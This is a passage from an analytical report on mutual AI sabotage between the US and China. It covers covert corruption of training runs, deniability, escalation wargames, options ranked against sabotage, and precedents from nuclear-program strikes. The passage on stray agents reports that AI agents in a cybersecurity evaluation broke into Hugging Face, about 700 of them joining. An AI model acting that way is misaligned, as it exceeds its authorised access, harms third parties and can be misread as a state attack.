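Delaney's estimate of 25 percent for MAIM rests on the three claims described earlier: that China would fear becoming powerless, that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and that the United States would back down. Most of Delaney's reasons for and against these claims concern what leaders would believe and dare to do, but some also concern whether sabotage would work.

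On the first claim, Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, since it has capable spies and the laboratories have weak security. A recursion that took months or years would leave time to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Even accurate reports from inside a laboratory might not persuade them, because tracking a technology is much easier than predicting how it will change the balance of power. Nuclear weapons might also protect China from a superintelligent rival, for instance if some had no network connection through which the rival could disable them.

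The objections to the second claim are that China may prefer to copy American models and stay close behind, and that it may fear American retaliation. Delaney adds that there may be no obvious moment to act, because the United States could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney also notes that cyberattacks are easier to justify than missiles because states already treat them as normal.

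Delaney gives this claim a 60 percent chance, which covers both whether China would attack and whether its attacks, by any means up to nuclear weapons, would cause a six-month delay. For example, China might have a 75 percent chance of attacking and an 80 percent chance of succeeding if it did. If it were just as likely to attack but used only covert cyber sabotage, with a 20 percent chance of causing a six-month delay, the claim's probability would fall to 15 percent. The 75 and 80 percent figures are guesses, as is the 20 percent, but a low chance of success fits the delay model, in which even 45 days of undetected corruption caused less than half of the required delay.

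The third claim makes little sense for sabotage that stays hidden. A government that thinks its training run failed by chance has no reason to back down and will start another. If it discovers the sabotage, it can give in, but it can also spread training over many sites or move it underground. Delaney answers that AI computing is now concentrated and fairly easy to damage, and that protecting it would take money and time, during which China might catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if no one attacked. This cost may be sabotage's most reliable effect, but it depends on the rival knowing about the threat.

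### How AI changes the balance

AI models can now find flaws in software much faster than people can, which should loosen the constraints that Maschmeyer describes. Attackers spend much of their time finding weaknesses and learning how an unfamiliar system works. Those who can do both in days could act sooner without giving up as much control. They could also prepare attacks on several laboratories at once, which used to require several teams of scarce specialists.

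Defenders can use the same models. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can have a model write and test a patch. The patch protects against everyone who knows about the flaw, but only on machines where someone has installed it. AI laboratories should be better at installing patches than power companies or hospitals, because they control most of their own software, employ excellent engineers, and can usually change a system without interrupting an essential service.

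AI also makes formal verification easier. This means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never letting one user read another's files. A correct proof rules out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has discovered yet, so an attacker with a better model gains nothing by searching for them. But a proof covers only the property that someone thought to state, and it depends on assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the system. It also can't stop an employee from betraying the company or show whether training data are accurate.

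The laboratory that a rival most wants to sabotage is also likely to have the best AI for defending itself. If China is six months behind, its hackers may attack with models that the American laboratory surpassed half a year ago. The United States would have the advantage if it sabotaged a Chinese laboratory while still in the lead. But American leaders would be most tempted to do so when China was about to overtake them, and by then most of that advantage would be gone.

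Faster patching also shortens the time that spies keep access they already have. If automated patching raised the monthly risk of losing access from the 10 percent assumed earlier to 30 percent, the chance of still having it after six months would fall from 53 to 12 percent. Waiting six months to learn whether the threat was real would then be the better choice only if the harm from a needless attack exceeded about 38 percent of the benefit from a justified one, up from about a fifth under the earlier assumption. Better defenses could therefore push a government to strike sooner and with less evidence, at least until it lost its access.

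AI probably affects different types of sabotage differently. To cause an outage, an attacker only has to get in and disrupt something. AI helps with getting in, but laboratories recover from outages quickly. Secretly corrupting a training run also requires detailed knowledge of that laboratory's methods, which general skill at finding security flaws doesn't provide. Models can also help engineers detect corruption by checking data, comparing repeated calculations, and reading far more records of a run than people could. During recursive self-improvement, fewer humans would be watching, so much would depend on whether the laboratory trusted the AI systems doing the checking.

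If defense does gain the advantage over offense, supporters of MAIM might not welcome it. Delaney observes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence could reasonably advise laboratories against adopting the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could still watch and disrupt them through their networks. A frightened government that could do neither might turn to physical attacks.

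## Whether covert sabotage would stay secret and limited

Leaders who choose covert sabotage over missiles are counting on secrecy to protect them from retaliation, but sabotage can cause a war even if nobody proves who did it. Exposure also does not always lead to war.

### Undetected, unproven or unmentioned

When people call an operation deniable, they may mean that the victim hasn't noticed it, that the victim can't prove who did it, or that the victim knows who did it and has decided not to say so. One operation can pass through all three conditions. Suppose Chinese hackers corrupt a training run at an American company. For six weeks the engineers blame their own choices. Then one of them finds altered files, and the company knows it was sabotaged but can't tell whether by China, Russia, a competitor or an angry employee. A month later the NSA intercepts a message that identifies the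 Chinese unit. The president can now accuse China publicly or stay silent, which would let China stay silent too.

China is fully safe from retaliation only during those first six weeks, and one alert engineer could cut that period short. After that, its safety depends on American doubt, and a president doesn't need as much proof as a court does. An assessment made with 80 percent confidence might be enough for a secret reprisal but not for a public accusation at the United Nations. Publishing the evidence may also expose unpatched weaknesses or detection methods that the victim wants to protect, as Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) point out in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*. Outsiders can therefore easily mistake a government that withholds its evidence for one that has none.

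An attacker can also deny or refuse to acknowledge an operation that is widely known to be its own. Russia denied sending soldiers without insignia into Ukraine, though hardly anyone doubted that they were Russian. Israel said nothing for over a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility. Survey experiments have found that an attacker's denial still lowers Americans' support for retaliation when the evidence contradicts it, although the effect shrinks as the evidence gets stronger.

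### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

The political scientist Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* explains why a victim might help its attacker keep the attack secret. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to spring 1953. American intelligence soon found out. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, quotes memos from the time describing a "de facto air war" between the Soviet Union and the UN forces. The US government nevertheless kept the secret for about half a century.

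Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited and that publicity would have made this harder. Hawks at home would have demanded revenge for an open attack. An open attack might also have convinced the other side that the attacker no longer cared about limits, while a hidden attack showed that the attacker cared enough to fight but was still holding back. Carson calls the resulting silence collusion, although the two sides rarely make an explicit agreement. He compares it to a theater in which rivals fight backstage, out of sight of an audience that would urge them on. His theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions he studied.

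An American president who learned of Chinese sabotage would have similar reasons to stay silent. If the news got out, members of Congress would probably demand a response at least as damaging as the attack. The president could instead secretly have the damage repaired and order the sabotage of a Chinese training run in return. Carson suggests that a closed-door briefing on a covert cyber retaliation can also reassure hawkish legislators that the president is doing more than it appears. Silence reduces public pressure but not necessarily the fighting. The two countries could sabotage each other's training runs for a year while ordinary diplomacy continued.

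Sabotage of an AI company would be harder to keep secret than the role of Soviet pilots in Korea was in 1951. The US government controlled most of what Americans knew about those pilots, but hundreds of employees at an AI company might know that someone had corrupted its model. The company would also have to explain the delay to investors and customers. Winter-Levy thinks Carson pays too little attention to how smartphones, commercial satellite images and private investigators have made covert action easier to expose, and notes that the book covers cyberspace only briefly.

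Silence also carries political risks, especially in a democracy. Jessica Weeks, one of the reviewers, points out that a leader who responds only in secret may look passive, and that if the secret leaks, voters may feel the leader evaded checks and balances. The book describes few covert interventions by democracies that weren't part of a larger, open effort. Chinese leaders don't face elections, so they might find it easier than an American president to keep quiet about being sabotaged.

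Dan Reiter, another reviewer, observes that a covert intervention has to stay fairly small. In October 1950 a small secret force could not have saved North Korea, so China sent one too large to hide, despite the risk of American attacks on Chinese territory. Similarly, any sabotage a government could hide might be too small to hold back several AI companies for six months.

### What the record shows

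Researchers usually define escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, and a Hoover Institution presentation (2020) uses the same definition. If a country whose data has been corrupted corrupts the attacker's data in return, it has probably not escalated the conflict, but responding with an airstrike would be an escalation.

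Most research finds that cyber operations rarely lead to escalation. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied known cyber operations between rival states and concluded in 2018 that they were not a path toward escalation. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes experiments with similar results, using crisis games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. In the survey, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted offensive escalation. In the games, players acting for Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

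In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked whether Americans care how an attacker does damage or only how much. Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider called this difference a "firebreak", after the cleared strips that stop forest fires from spreading.

In *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, Lonergan and Lonergan used case studies to examine why governments hold back. They found that secrecy and plausible deniability give leaders time to calm down, and that leaders hesitate to give up access to a rival's network for an attack because that access is so valuable for intelligence. They made an exception for the narrow set of cases where a cyber operation threatens systems connected to nuclear weapons.

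The newest experiment is less reassuring. Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack in Somalia that killed four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. They varied whether it was an armed attack or a cyberattack, and whether it came from Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. The cadets then chose a response from a list ranging from doing nothing to an armed attack on the state responsible.

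About 41 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. Part of this gap reflects how escalation was measured, since an armed attack leaves fewer higher steps to take. But measurement doesn't explain all of it. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent of cadets escalated, compared with the 43 percent expected if they had picked at random. A third of all cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to answer it with armed force, so the firebreak between cyberattacks and armed force is far from complete.

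Deniability made the responses milder. When Iran's army was the attacker, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents whom Iran was known to sponsor, only 7 percent did, even though 71 percent of that group considered the ties strong. One cadet worried that the United States would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran without proof, but most said they were trying to balance deterring further attacks with avoiding a larger war.

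A saboteur could conclude from this experiment that hiding its role would soften the victim's response but not prevent it. The comparison has limits. Cadets don't make presidential decisions, and Iran has no nuclear weapons, so attacking it is less dangerous than attacking China. The imaginary cyberattack also killed four soldiers in Somalia, whereas a corrupted model might harm nobody directly. But those deaths wouldn't threaten the survival of the United States.

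### A way into the enemy's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a larger set of wargames to examine how cyber operations affect decisions when survival is at stake. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power. In the milder crisis, an equally strong neighbor seized a disputed region. In the severe one, the neighbor invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

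The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had access to the neighbor's nuclear command system and could use it to temporarily stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbor had the same access to their system. Teams in the third had both the access and the weakness, and teams in the fourth had neither.

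| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Planned the cyberattack in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Access and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30%, counted together with the teams that had neither | None |
| Neither | 28% | See the row above | None |

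Fear mostly made teams more cautious, although many scholars had expected frightened teams to use their weapons before a cyberattack could disable them. Confidence was more dangerous. The researchers described the access and the weakness in nearly identical, hedged language, but players trusted their own access and sometimes played down their own weakness. Just over 30 percent of the teams without any access still included the cyberattack in their plans.

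Access also encouraged players to use other kinds of force. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbor's nuclear forces. Nineteen of them combined the cyberattack with other means, such as airstrikes or commando raids, while only four relied on other means alone. Many players called the cyberattack less escalatory because it was covert. A government with access to a rival's AI laboratory might likewise see malware as less escalatory, but also prepare missiles in case it failed.

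In the milder crisis, teams with both access and a weakness used their access only about half as often as teams with access alone, so mutual vulnerability seemed to restrain them. In the severe crisis, 92 percent of the teams with both used their access. Some said they attacked because they assumed the neighbor had already compromised their system. If governments behave similarly, the threat of mutual sabotage behind MAIM would restrain them when they felt fairly safe but not when they felt desperate.

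The wargames exaggerate the danger in some respects. The designers deliberately made the cyberattack far more effective than a real one would probably be, and the teams had no live opponent who could punish a rash move. The 115 teams were split into four groups, and the percentages for nuclear use represent only about nine teams. Players also had no real country at stake, which may have made them bolder or more careless.

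Sabotaging an AI program could raise the risk of unintended nuclear escalation, even though it would not normally involve nuclear weapons. *Cyber operations and nuclear stability* argues that this risk rises when networks are complex and entangled. Suppose a military uses a commercial model to sort warnings of missile launches, and a rival corrupts that model to damage the company that makes it. The military might discover the tampering and conclude that the rival is disabling its warning system before an attack. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists confused decision-making and miscalculation among the underappreciated risks of hacking nuclear command systems in a crisis. A saboteur could create some of those risks without intending to affect such a system.

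### Selection and stakes

The record of past cyber operations probably understates how risky the next one might be, because leaders choose which operations to carry out. Suppose they consider 90 minor operations, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a military confrontation, and ten serious ones, each with a 30 percent chance. They approve all 90 minor operations and one serious one. The expected number of confrontations is then 1.2 in 91 operations, or 1.3 percent. A researcher would be correct to report that cyber operations rarely escalate, but a leader who used that rate to judge the next serious operation would underestimate its risk by a factor of more than 20.

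Another selection effect makes retaliation look more common than it was. Researchers can't count operations that nobody discovered, and those presumably provoked no retaliation. But an attack on a rival's most valued technology would be the kind of serious operation that leaders have mostly avoided.

In a review of Carson's work on secret wars, John Schuessler argues that the conflicts Carson studied stayed limited because "major powers could afford to lose" them. He doubts that the United States and China would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Carson replies that leaders of all kinds usually want to avoid large-scale escalation, since a catastrophic war would rarely help them stay in power. This is a good reason to expect caution, but a weaker one if leaders think losing the AI race would also be catastrophic.

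A victim that was about to build decisive AI would have a strong reason for restraint. If it could restart its training run and still finish first, losing a few months would harm it far less than a war with a nuclear power, which might destroy its data centers and its cities. It could repair the damage, improve its security and deal with the saboteur later from a much stronger position. This reasoning fails if the victim expects the sabotage to continue indefinitely or believes that the saboteur is about to take the lead, because it would then fear that its rival will build decisive AI first, the same fear that led the rival to attack.

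An outage that sets the victim back ten days will probably not start a war, but it won't change who wins the race either. Sabotage that erases the victim's lead might be worth the trouble, but the victim would find it harder to forgive if it found out.

Neither government currently appears to see the contest as desperate. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Past restraint is a fairly good guide to how either government would act while it holds these views. But a government that holds them has little reason to sabotage a rival, and the evidence is weakest for how it would act if it did have a reason.

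### Spies, accidents and stray AI agents

A victim could also escalate over sabotage that never happened. Volt Typhoon's choice of targets suggested preparation for attack, but hackers found in an AI laboratory could be either spies or saboteurs, because the laboratory has so many secrets worth stealing. Espionage would be the more likely explanation, but a frightened government might think it safer to assume sabotage, especially if the laboratory was about to finish its most important model.

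Ordinary failures could be just as misleading. As an invented example, suppose American laboratories have 200 serious unexplained failures in a year and China caused two of them. If investigators recognize real sabotage 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspect it in 5 percent of accidents, they will report about 12 suspected cases, roughly ten of them accidents. When sabotage is rare and failures are common, even careful investigators will produce mostly false alarms, and a government that expects sabotage will be inclined to believe them.

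AI agents can also break into systems without any government ordering it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American laboratory without government orders, investigators could correctly trace the intrusion to China but wrongly conclude that the Chinese government had ordered it. The government's denial would be true but would sound the same as a false one.

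A hotline or a prior agreement to share information about such incidents might help if each government trusted what the other said. Decades of implausible denials about their hackers make that less likely, even when one government is truthfully explaining an accident.

### A threat that spoils when shown

Deterrence requires a threat that the adversary knows about. Missiles make this easy, because a government can test one in public without making the others less effective. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, demonstrating a cyber capability can weaken the threat by prompting the target to patch the flaw or adapt in other ways.

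Suppose American hackers have access to a Chinese laboratory's training cluster, and the United States wants to discourage the laboratory from starting an intelligence recursion. It could prove its access by sending the laboratory's director a confidential file from his own server. By the next morning, his engineers would have disconnected the server and begun searching the rest of the network. By proving that it could sabotage the laboratory, the United States might lose its ability to do so.

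A state has some ways around this problem. It could reveal access that it was about to lose anyway, or only one of several footholds. It could also threaten an outcome without explaining how it would cause it, and rely on a reputation for breaking into well-protected systems. Stuxnet gave the United States some of that reputation, and Volt Typhoon may have done the same for China. But a rival can't judge from a general reputation whether a given laboratory is vulnerable this year, and the laboratory's engineers may believe, perhaps correctly, that they have closed every gap.

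One team in the wargames by Schneider and colleagues wanted its attack on the neighbor's nuclear command to stay secret and also send a message: "Try to keep undercover, but our goal is to show we can defend ourselves." An attack can do both only if the neighbor's leaders learn who was responsible and nobody else does. Carson's cases suggest this can happen, since rival governments often detected secret interventions that their publics didn't know about. But an attacker can't count on it, and sabotage that looks like an engineering failure is especially unlikely to send a clear message.

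A government that mainly wants to deter a rival has reason to threaten something visible, such as a missile strike on a data center, while one that has given up on deterrence and only wants to stop the program has reason to use its malware without disclosing it. Covert sabotage is therefore more plausible as a first act than as a standing threat, and the victim may get no warning that it has crossed a line.

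### A hair-trigger balance

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assessed MAIM shortly after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. They think the threat lacks credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Like Arnold, they doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to act on. Mazarr later restated their main criticisms.

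They also doubt that the threat would deter, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could prevent the strike, which gives it a reason to hurry. Their most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both sides to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. Each side would watch the other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

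The objection about hundreds of targets applies much more to missiles than to covert sabotage, which could begin with one company's training run. The objection about hurrying fits covert sabotage better, because a laboratory that suspects hackers in its network might skip safety tests to finish before they act, or let its AI systems work with less human supervision. Some wargame teams reacted similarly when they learned of the weakness in their nuclear command, giving launch authority to lower-ranking officers or to machines.

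Mazarr argues that MAIM also rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War deterrence it is modeled on. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, so both could safely wait. Under MAIM, each side must be ready to strike first, which makes waiting dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that waiting is dangerous anyway if a rival is about to gain a monopoly on power. The disagreement is therefore largely about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with no single moment that lets one country dominate.

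If Mazarr is right, leaders have less reason to panic, but they also have no clear line for judging when panic is unwarranted. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists unclear red lines, limited visibility and difficult attribution among the features that distinguish MAIM from nuclear deterrence. Root adds several complications to the basic game between the United States and China, including powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each makes the rivalry in the model less stable.

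Sarah Kreps argues, unusually, that the same ambiguity means faster development could improve stability. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she describes the long uncertain period before AGI as the main source of danger, because it gives governments so many chances to miscalculate. A shorter period would leave fewer occasions for a mistaken attack, but also less time to investigate each suspicious failure, and governments that feel rushed tend to investigate badly.

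Other proposals try to make sabotage less rewarding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Mazarr proposes dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, along with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's programs. A country that could restore its model within a week would have less need to retaliate quickly and could spend a month finding out what went wrong. A government can also publicize much of its resilience without losing it, because backup copies in several places remain useful after a rival learns that they exist.

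## How sabotage ranks against other first steps

Governments that fear a rival's AI program have many options besides sabotage, and they have already tried some of them. Whether sabotage is the "most likely first step" depends on which options count as steps and who is counting them.

### What "first" can mean

If a first step is any act meant to slow a rival, the United States took it in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American efforts as an attempt "to slow the ability of Chinese companies to develop advanced models". Under this broad definition, export controls came first, and the claim about sabotage is wrong for the United States. The policy is still contested. In September 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington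 think tank, treated whether to restrict China's access to the best chips as an open question (CNAS 2026).

The claim that sabotage would come first is more plausible if it covers only acts of force, which excludes export controls. A government could rely on export controls, talks and espionage for ten years and still choose sabotage as its first use of force.

The public may learn of a different act first. Security researchers exposed Stuxnet almost 16 years before they exposed fast16, even though fast16 is older. Suppose American hackers ruin a Chinese training run in January and the engineers blame themselves. In April, Chinese agents burn down an electrical substation next to an American data center. Newspapers would report the fire as the first attack, and most Americans would regard any reprisal as self-defense.

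Secrecy also makes the claim hard to disprove. Even if the first publicly known attack on an AI program were a missile strike, supporters of the claim could still argue that covert sabotage had been tried earlier and failed.

### Eight options, five tests

Nobody has tried most of the options in the table against a leading AI program, so the entries are rough judgments based on the most comparable cases. "Delay" means how much later the rival would reach its goal.

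| Option | Preparation time | Expected delay | Reversibility | Deniability | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage | Months or years to gain access; days if hackers already have it | Days for an outage, perhaps weeks or months for hidden corruption | Fairly high, because copies survive, though trust in a model may not | High until discovery, then uncertain | Low for a brief outage; higher if it costs the rival its lead |
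| Export controls | Months to write; longer to win over allies | Possibly large, but it builds up slowly | High, because a government can lift them, but the rival may by then make its own chips | None, because they are public law | Very low; no war has followed since 2022 |
| Theft of models | Much the same as for cyber sabotage | None; the thief catches up instead | Low, because the owner can't take the knowledge back | High, because nothing breaks | Low, because states tolerate spying |
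| Recruiting insiders | Months or years to find and win over the right person | None from spying; weeks or months if the insider corrupts a project | Depends on what the insider does | Moderate, because a captured insider can talk | Low for spying, moderate for sabotage |
| Tampering with supplies | Probably a year or more, because it must fit the target's orders | Months, if the target must replace many chips | Low, because the target needs new hardware | Moderate, because the altered part is evidence | Moderate, because it may also harm other customers |
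| Open threats | Days, if the means exist | None unless the rival gives in | High on paper, but backing down is embarrassing | None, because the rival must know who is threatening | Moderate, because both sides stake their reputations |
| Negotiation | Months or years | Anything from none to a lasting halt | High, because either side can withdraw | Not needed | Lowest |
| Physical strikes | Days or weeks for missiles; longer for covert arson | Months or years if they destroy scarce chips; less if other sites take over | Lowest, especially if people die | Almost none for missiles, some for arson | Highest |

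Cyber sabotage isn't the clear best option on any of these tests. Negotiation is safer, missiles can destroy more, and theft gives a lagging government something it can use. Sabotage appeals to leaders who have decided that the peaceful options are too slow and the violent ones too dangerous, as Bush apparently had when his advisers brought him the plan for Stuxnet.

Export controls are especially weak against an imminent threat, because a ban on new chips does little about the chips a laboratory has already installed. If American intelligence learned that a Chinese company would start an intelligence recursion in six weeks, tighter controls might hurt the company's next project but would barely affect the one about to start.

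Negotiation is also slow, but it doesn't exclude the other options. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Each government's hackers could look for ways into the other's laboratories during those talks. But using that access for sabotage would be riskier than it is now, because its discovery might end the talks.

An open threat is a closer alternative to covert sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine in TIME that if China were close to superintelligence, the United States might "resort to threatening sabotage in the form of cyberattacks". A successful threat would make the attack unnecessary, but a failed one would put the laboratory on alert and make the country that issued it an obvious suspect in any later sabotage. Leaders who intend to keep their role secret would therefore have to act without threatening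 first.

Recruiting an insider is the closest alternative to hacking as a first step. According to a data set described by Georgia Tech, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine foreign nuclear programs. Recruiting an AI engineer would be far less brutal, and the engineer would already have the legitimate access and understanding of the project that outside hackers spend years acquiring.

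An operation can combine cyber sabotage with physical access. Stuxnet was cyber sabotage, but someone had to carry it into the plant. It is therefore safer to predict that the first forcible step will be covert sabotage of some kind than to predict that hackers will do it over the internet.

The ranking depends heavily on time. A government with two years can try controls and talks first while it develops access to the rival's systems. If it has only one month and no access, it may be unable to use cyber sabotage and have to choose between threatening, bombing and accepting the result. The case for cyber sabotage as the first forcible step is strongest between these extremes, when hackers already have access and leaders still have time to find out whether the attack worked.

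### What the CNAS study recommends

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, considers what the United States might do if China were about to build AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, was a national security official in the Obama administration. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and follows the competition through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to building it, one has it, and both have it.

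Two of its nine recommendations concern intervention. Stokes wants the government to hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of progress toward AGI, and programs to cushion its effects on society. Neither the list nor the executive summary mentions bombing.

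News coverage gave a different impression. According to the headline of *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes wanted strikes considered to keep China from reaching AGI. The Chinese news site 观察者网 went further, with a headline that the think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centers (*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, 2026). OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site, repeated that version and called the recommendation widely criticized.

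The journalists had a basis for mentioning strikes, because Stokes discusses bombing data centers, including before China has AGI. An exercise on how to intervene would presumably include that option. But a French trade-press article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Wilkins also quotes a passage on cyber sabotage, which Stokes thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes, like Delaney, therefore considers cyberattacks less dangerous than bombs, but Stokes doesn't predict that the United States would use either.

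The study also gives reasons not to hurry into an attack. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. AGI is also a less central goal for China's AI community than for Silicon Valley. If that is right, a country that came second would have some time to see what the winner could do with AGI before deciding whether to attack.

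RAND already runs a series of exercises like the one Stokes recommends. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants face an acute AI crisis in a discussion led by a simulated national security advisor. One benefit would probably be to show which options aren't available in practice. Stokes notes, for example, that for decades American intelligence hasn't been organized to steal technological secrets. If the United States proved unable to steal a Chinese model quickly, leaders in a hurry would have one fewer alternative to sabotage.

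### Iran's strikes on Amazon

AI infrastructure has already come under physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the very largest. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's facilities.

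Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones that are supposed to fail independently, so customers can keep running in one if another goes down. The Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. They disrupted about 60 cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and Kahn (2026) mentions outages in banking and payments in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Fire-suppression systems also caused water damage in some places. Backup sites in the same area protect well against equipment failures such as a broken cooling system, but less well against an enemy who can hit several sites with drones.

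Iran attacked openly and didn't try to make the damage look like an accident, but it was already at war. According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, the drones were part of a barrage against Gulf states the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. By then, deniability was worth almost nothing to Iran and there was little risk of starting a war, whereas a government at peace would care about both.

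The known disruptions also affected ordinary businesses rather than the training of an advanced model, so the strikes can't be used to estimate how long bombing would delay AGI. They do suggest that countries would follow the steps of an escalation ladder in order mainly in peacetime. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, either might bomb a data center without trying malware first.

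### How often governments held back

The best historical data on attacking a rival's feared technology concern nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases in which leaders attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) counted 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007, most of them during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The attacks on Iran in June 2025 came after their count.

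Governments considered attacking nuclear programs far more often than they attacked them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes roughly ten cases in which a government, or senior people in it, wanted to strike a program but did not. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an Indian attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s and didn't get it. The United States came close to striking North Korea in 1994 before the two countries reached a deal.

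Ten cases of restraint and two peacetime strikes would mean that leaders who seriously considered attacking did so about one time in six. The true share is probably lower, because historians learn about every bombed reactor but not about every plan that was never carried out.

President Kennedy's response to China's nuclear program in the early 1960s is an especially relevant precedent. He greatly feared a Chinese bomb, and his advisers gave him options that included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. The United States did neither, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Cyber sabotage would be easier to approve than sending saboteurs, because no one has to cross a border and risk capture.

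*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), a statistical study, found that three things made states more likely to attack nuclear programs or consider attacking them: earlier violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government there, and opposed foreign policies. FORRT's entry of the same title records that other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and got the same result for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not the explanation behind it.

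The United States and China last fought each other in Korea, and their foreign policies plainly conflict. The autocracy factor applies only to China, so the pattern suggests that the United States would be readier to attack a Chinese program than China would be to attack an American one. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a nondemocracy, although several democracies also worked on the bomb. Delaney's scenario, in which China is the saboteur, is the less typical case.

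Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings seem to conflict on whether fear of retaliation restrains attackers. Their 2010 analysis found that it didn't, but in Fuhrmann's case histories, the United States left the Chinese and North Korean programs alone partly because the consequences of an attack would have been too severe. The two findings may describe different stages of the decision. The 2010 data combine actual attacks with cases where leaders seriously considered one, and a leader can seriously consider an attack and then drop the idea after hearing how the enemy might respond. Fear of retaliation could therefore strongly affect the final decision without stopping leaders from asking for a plan.

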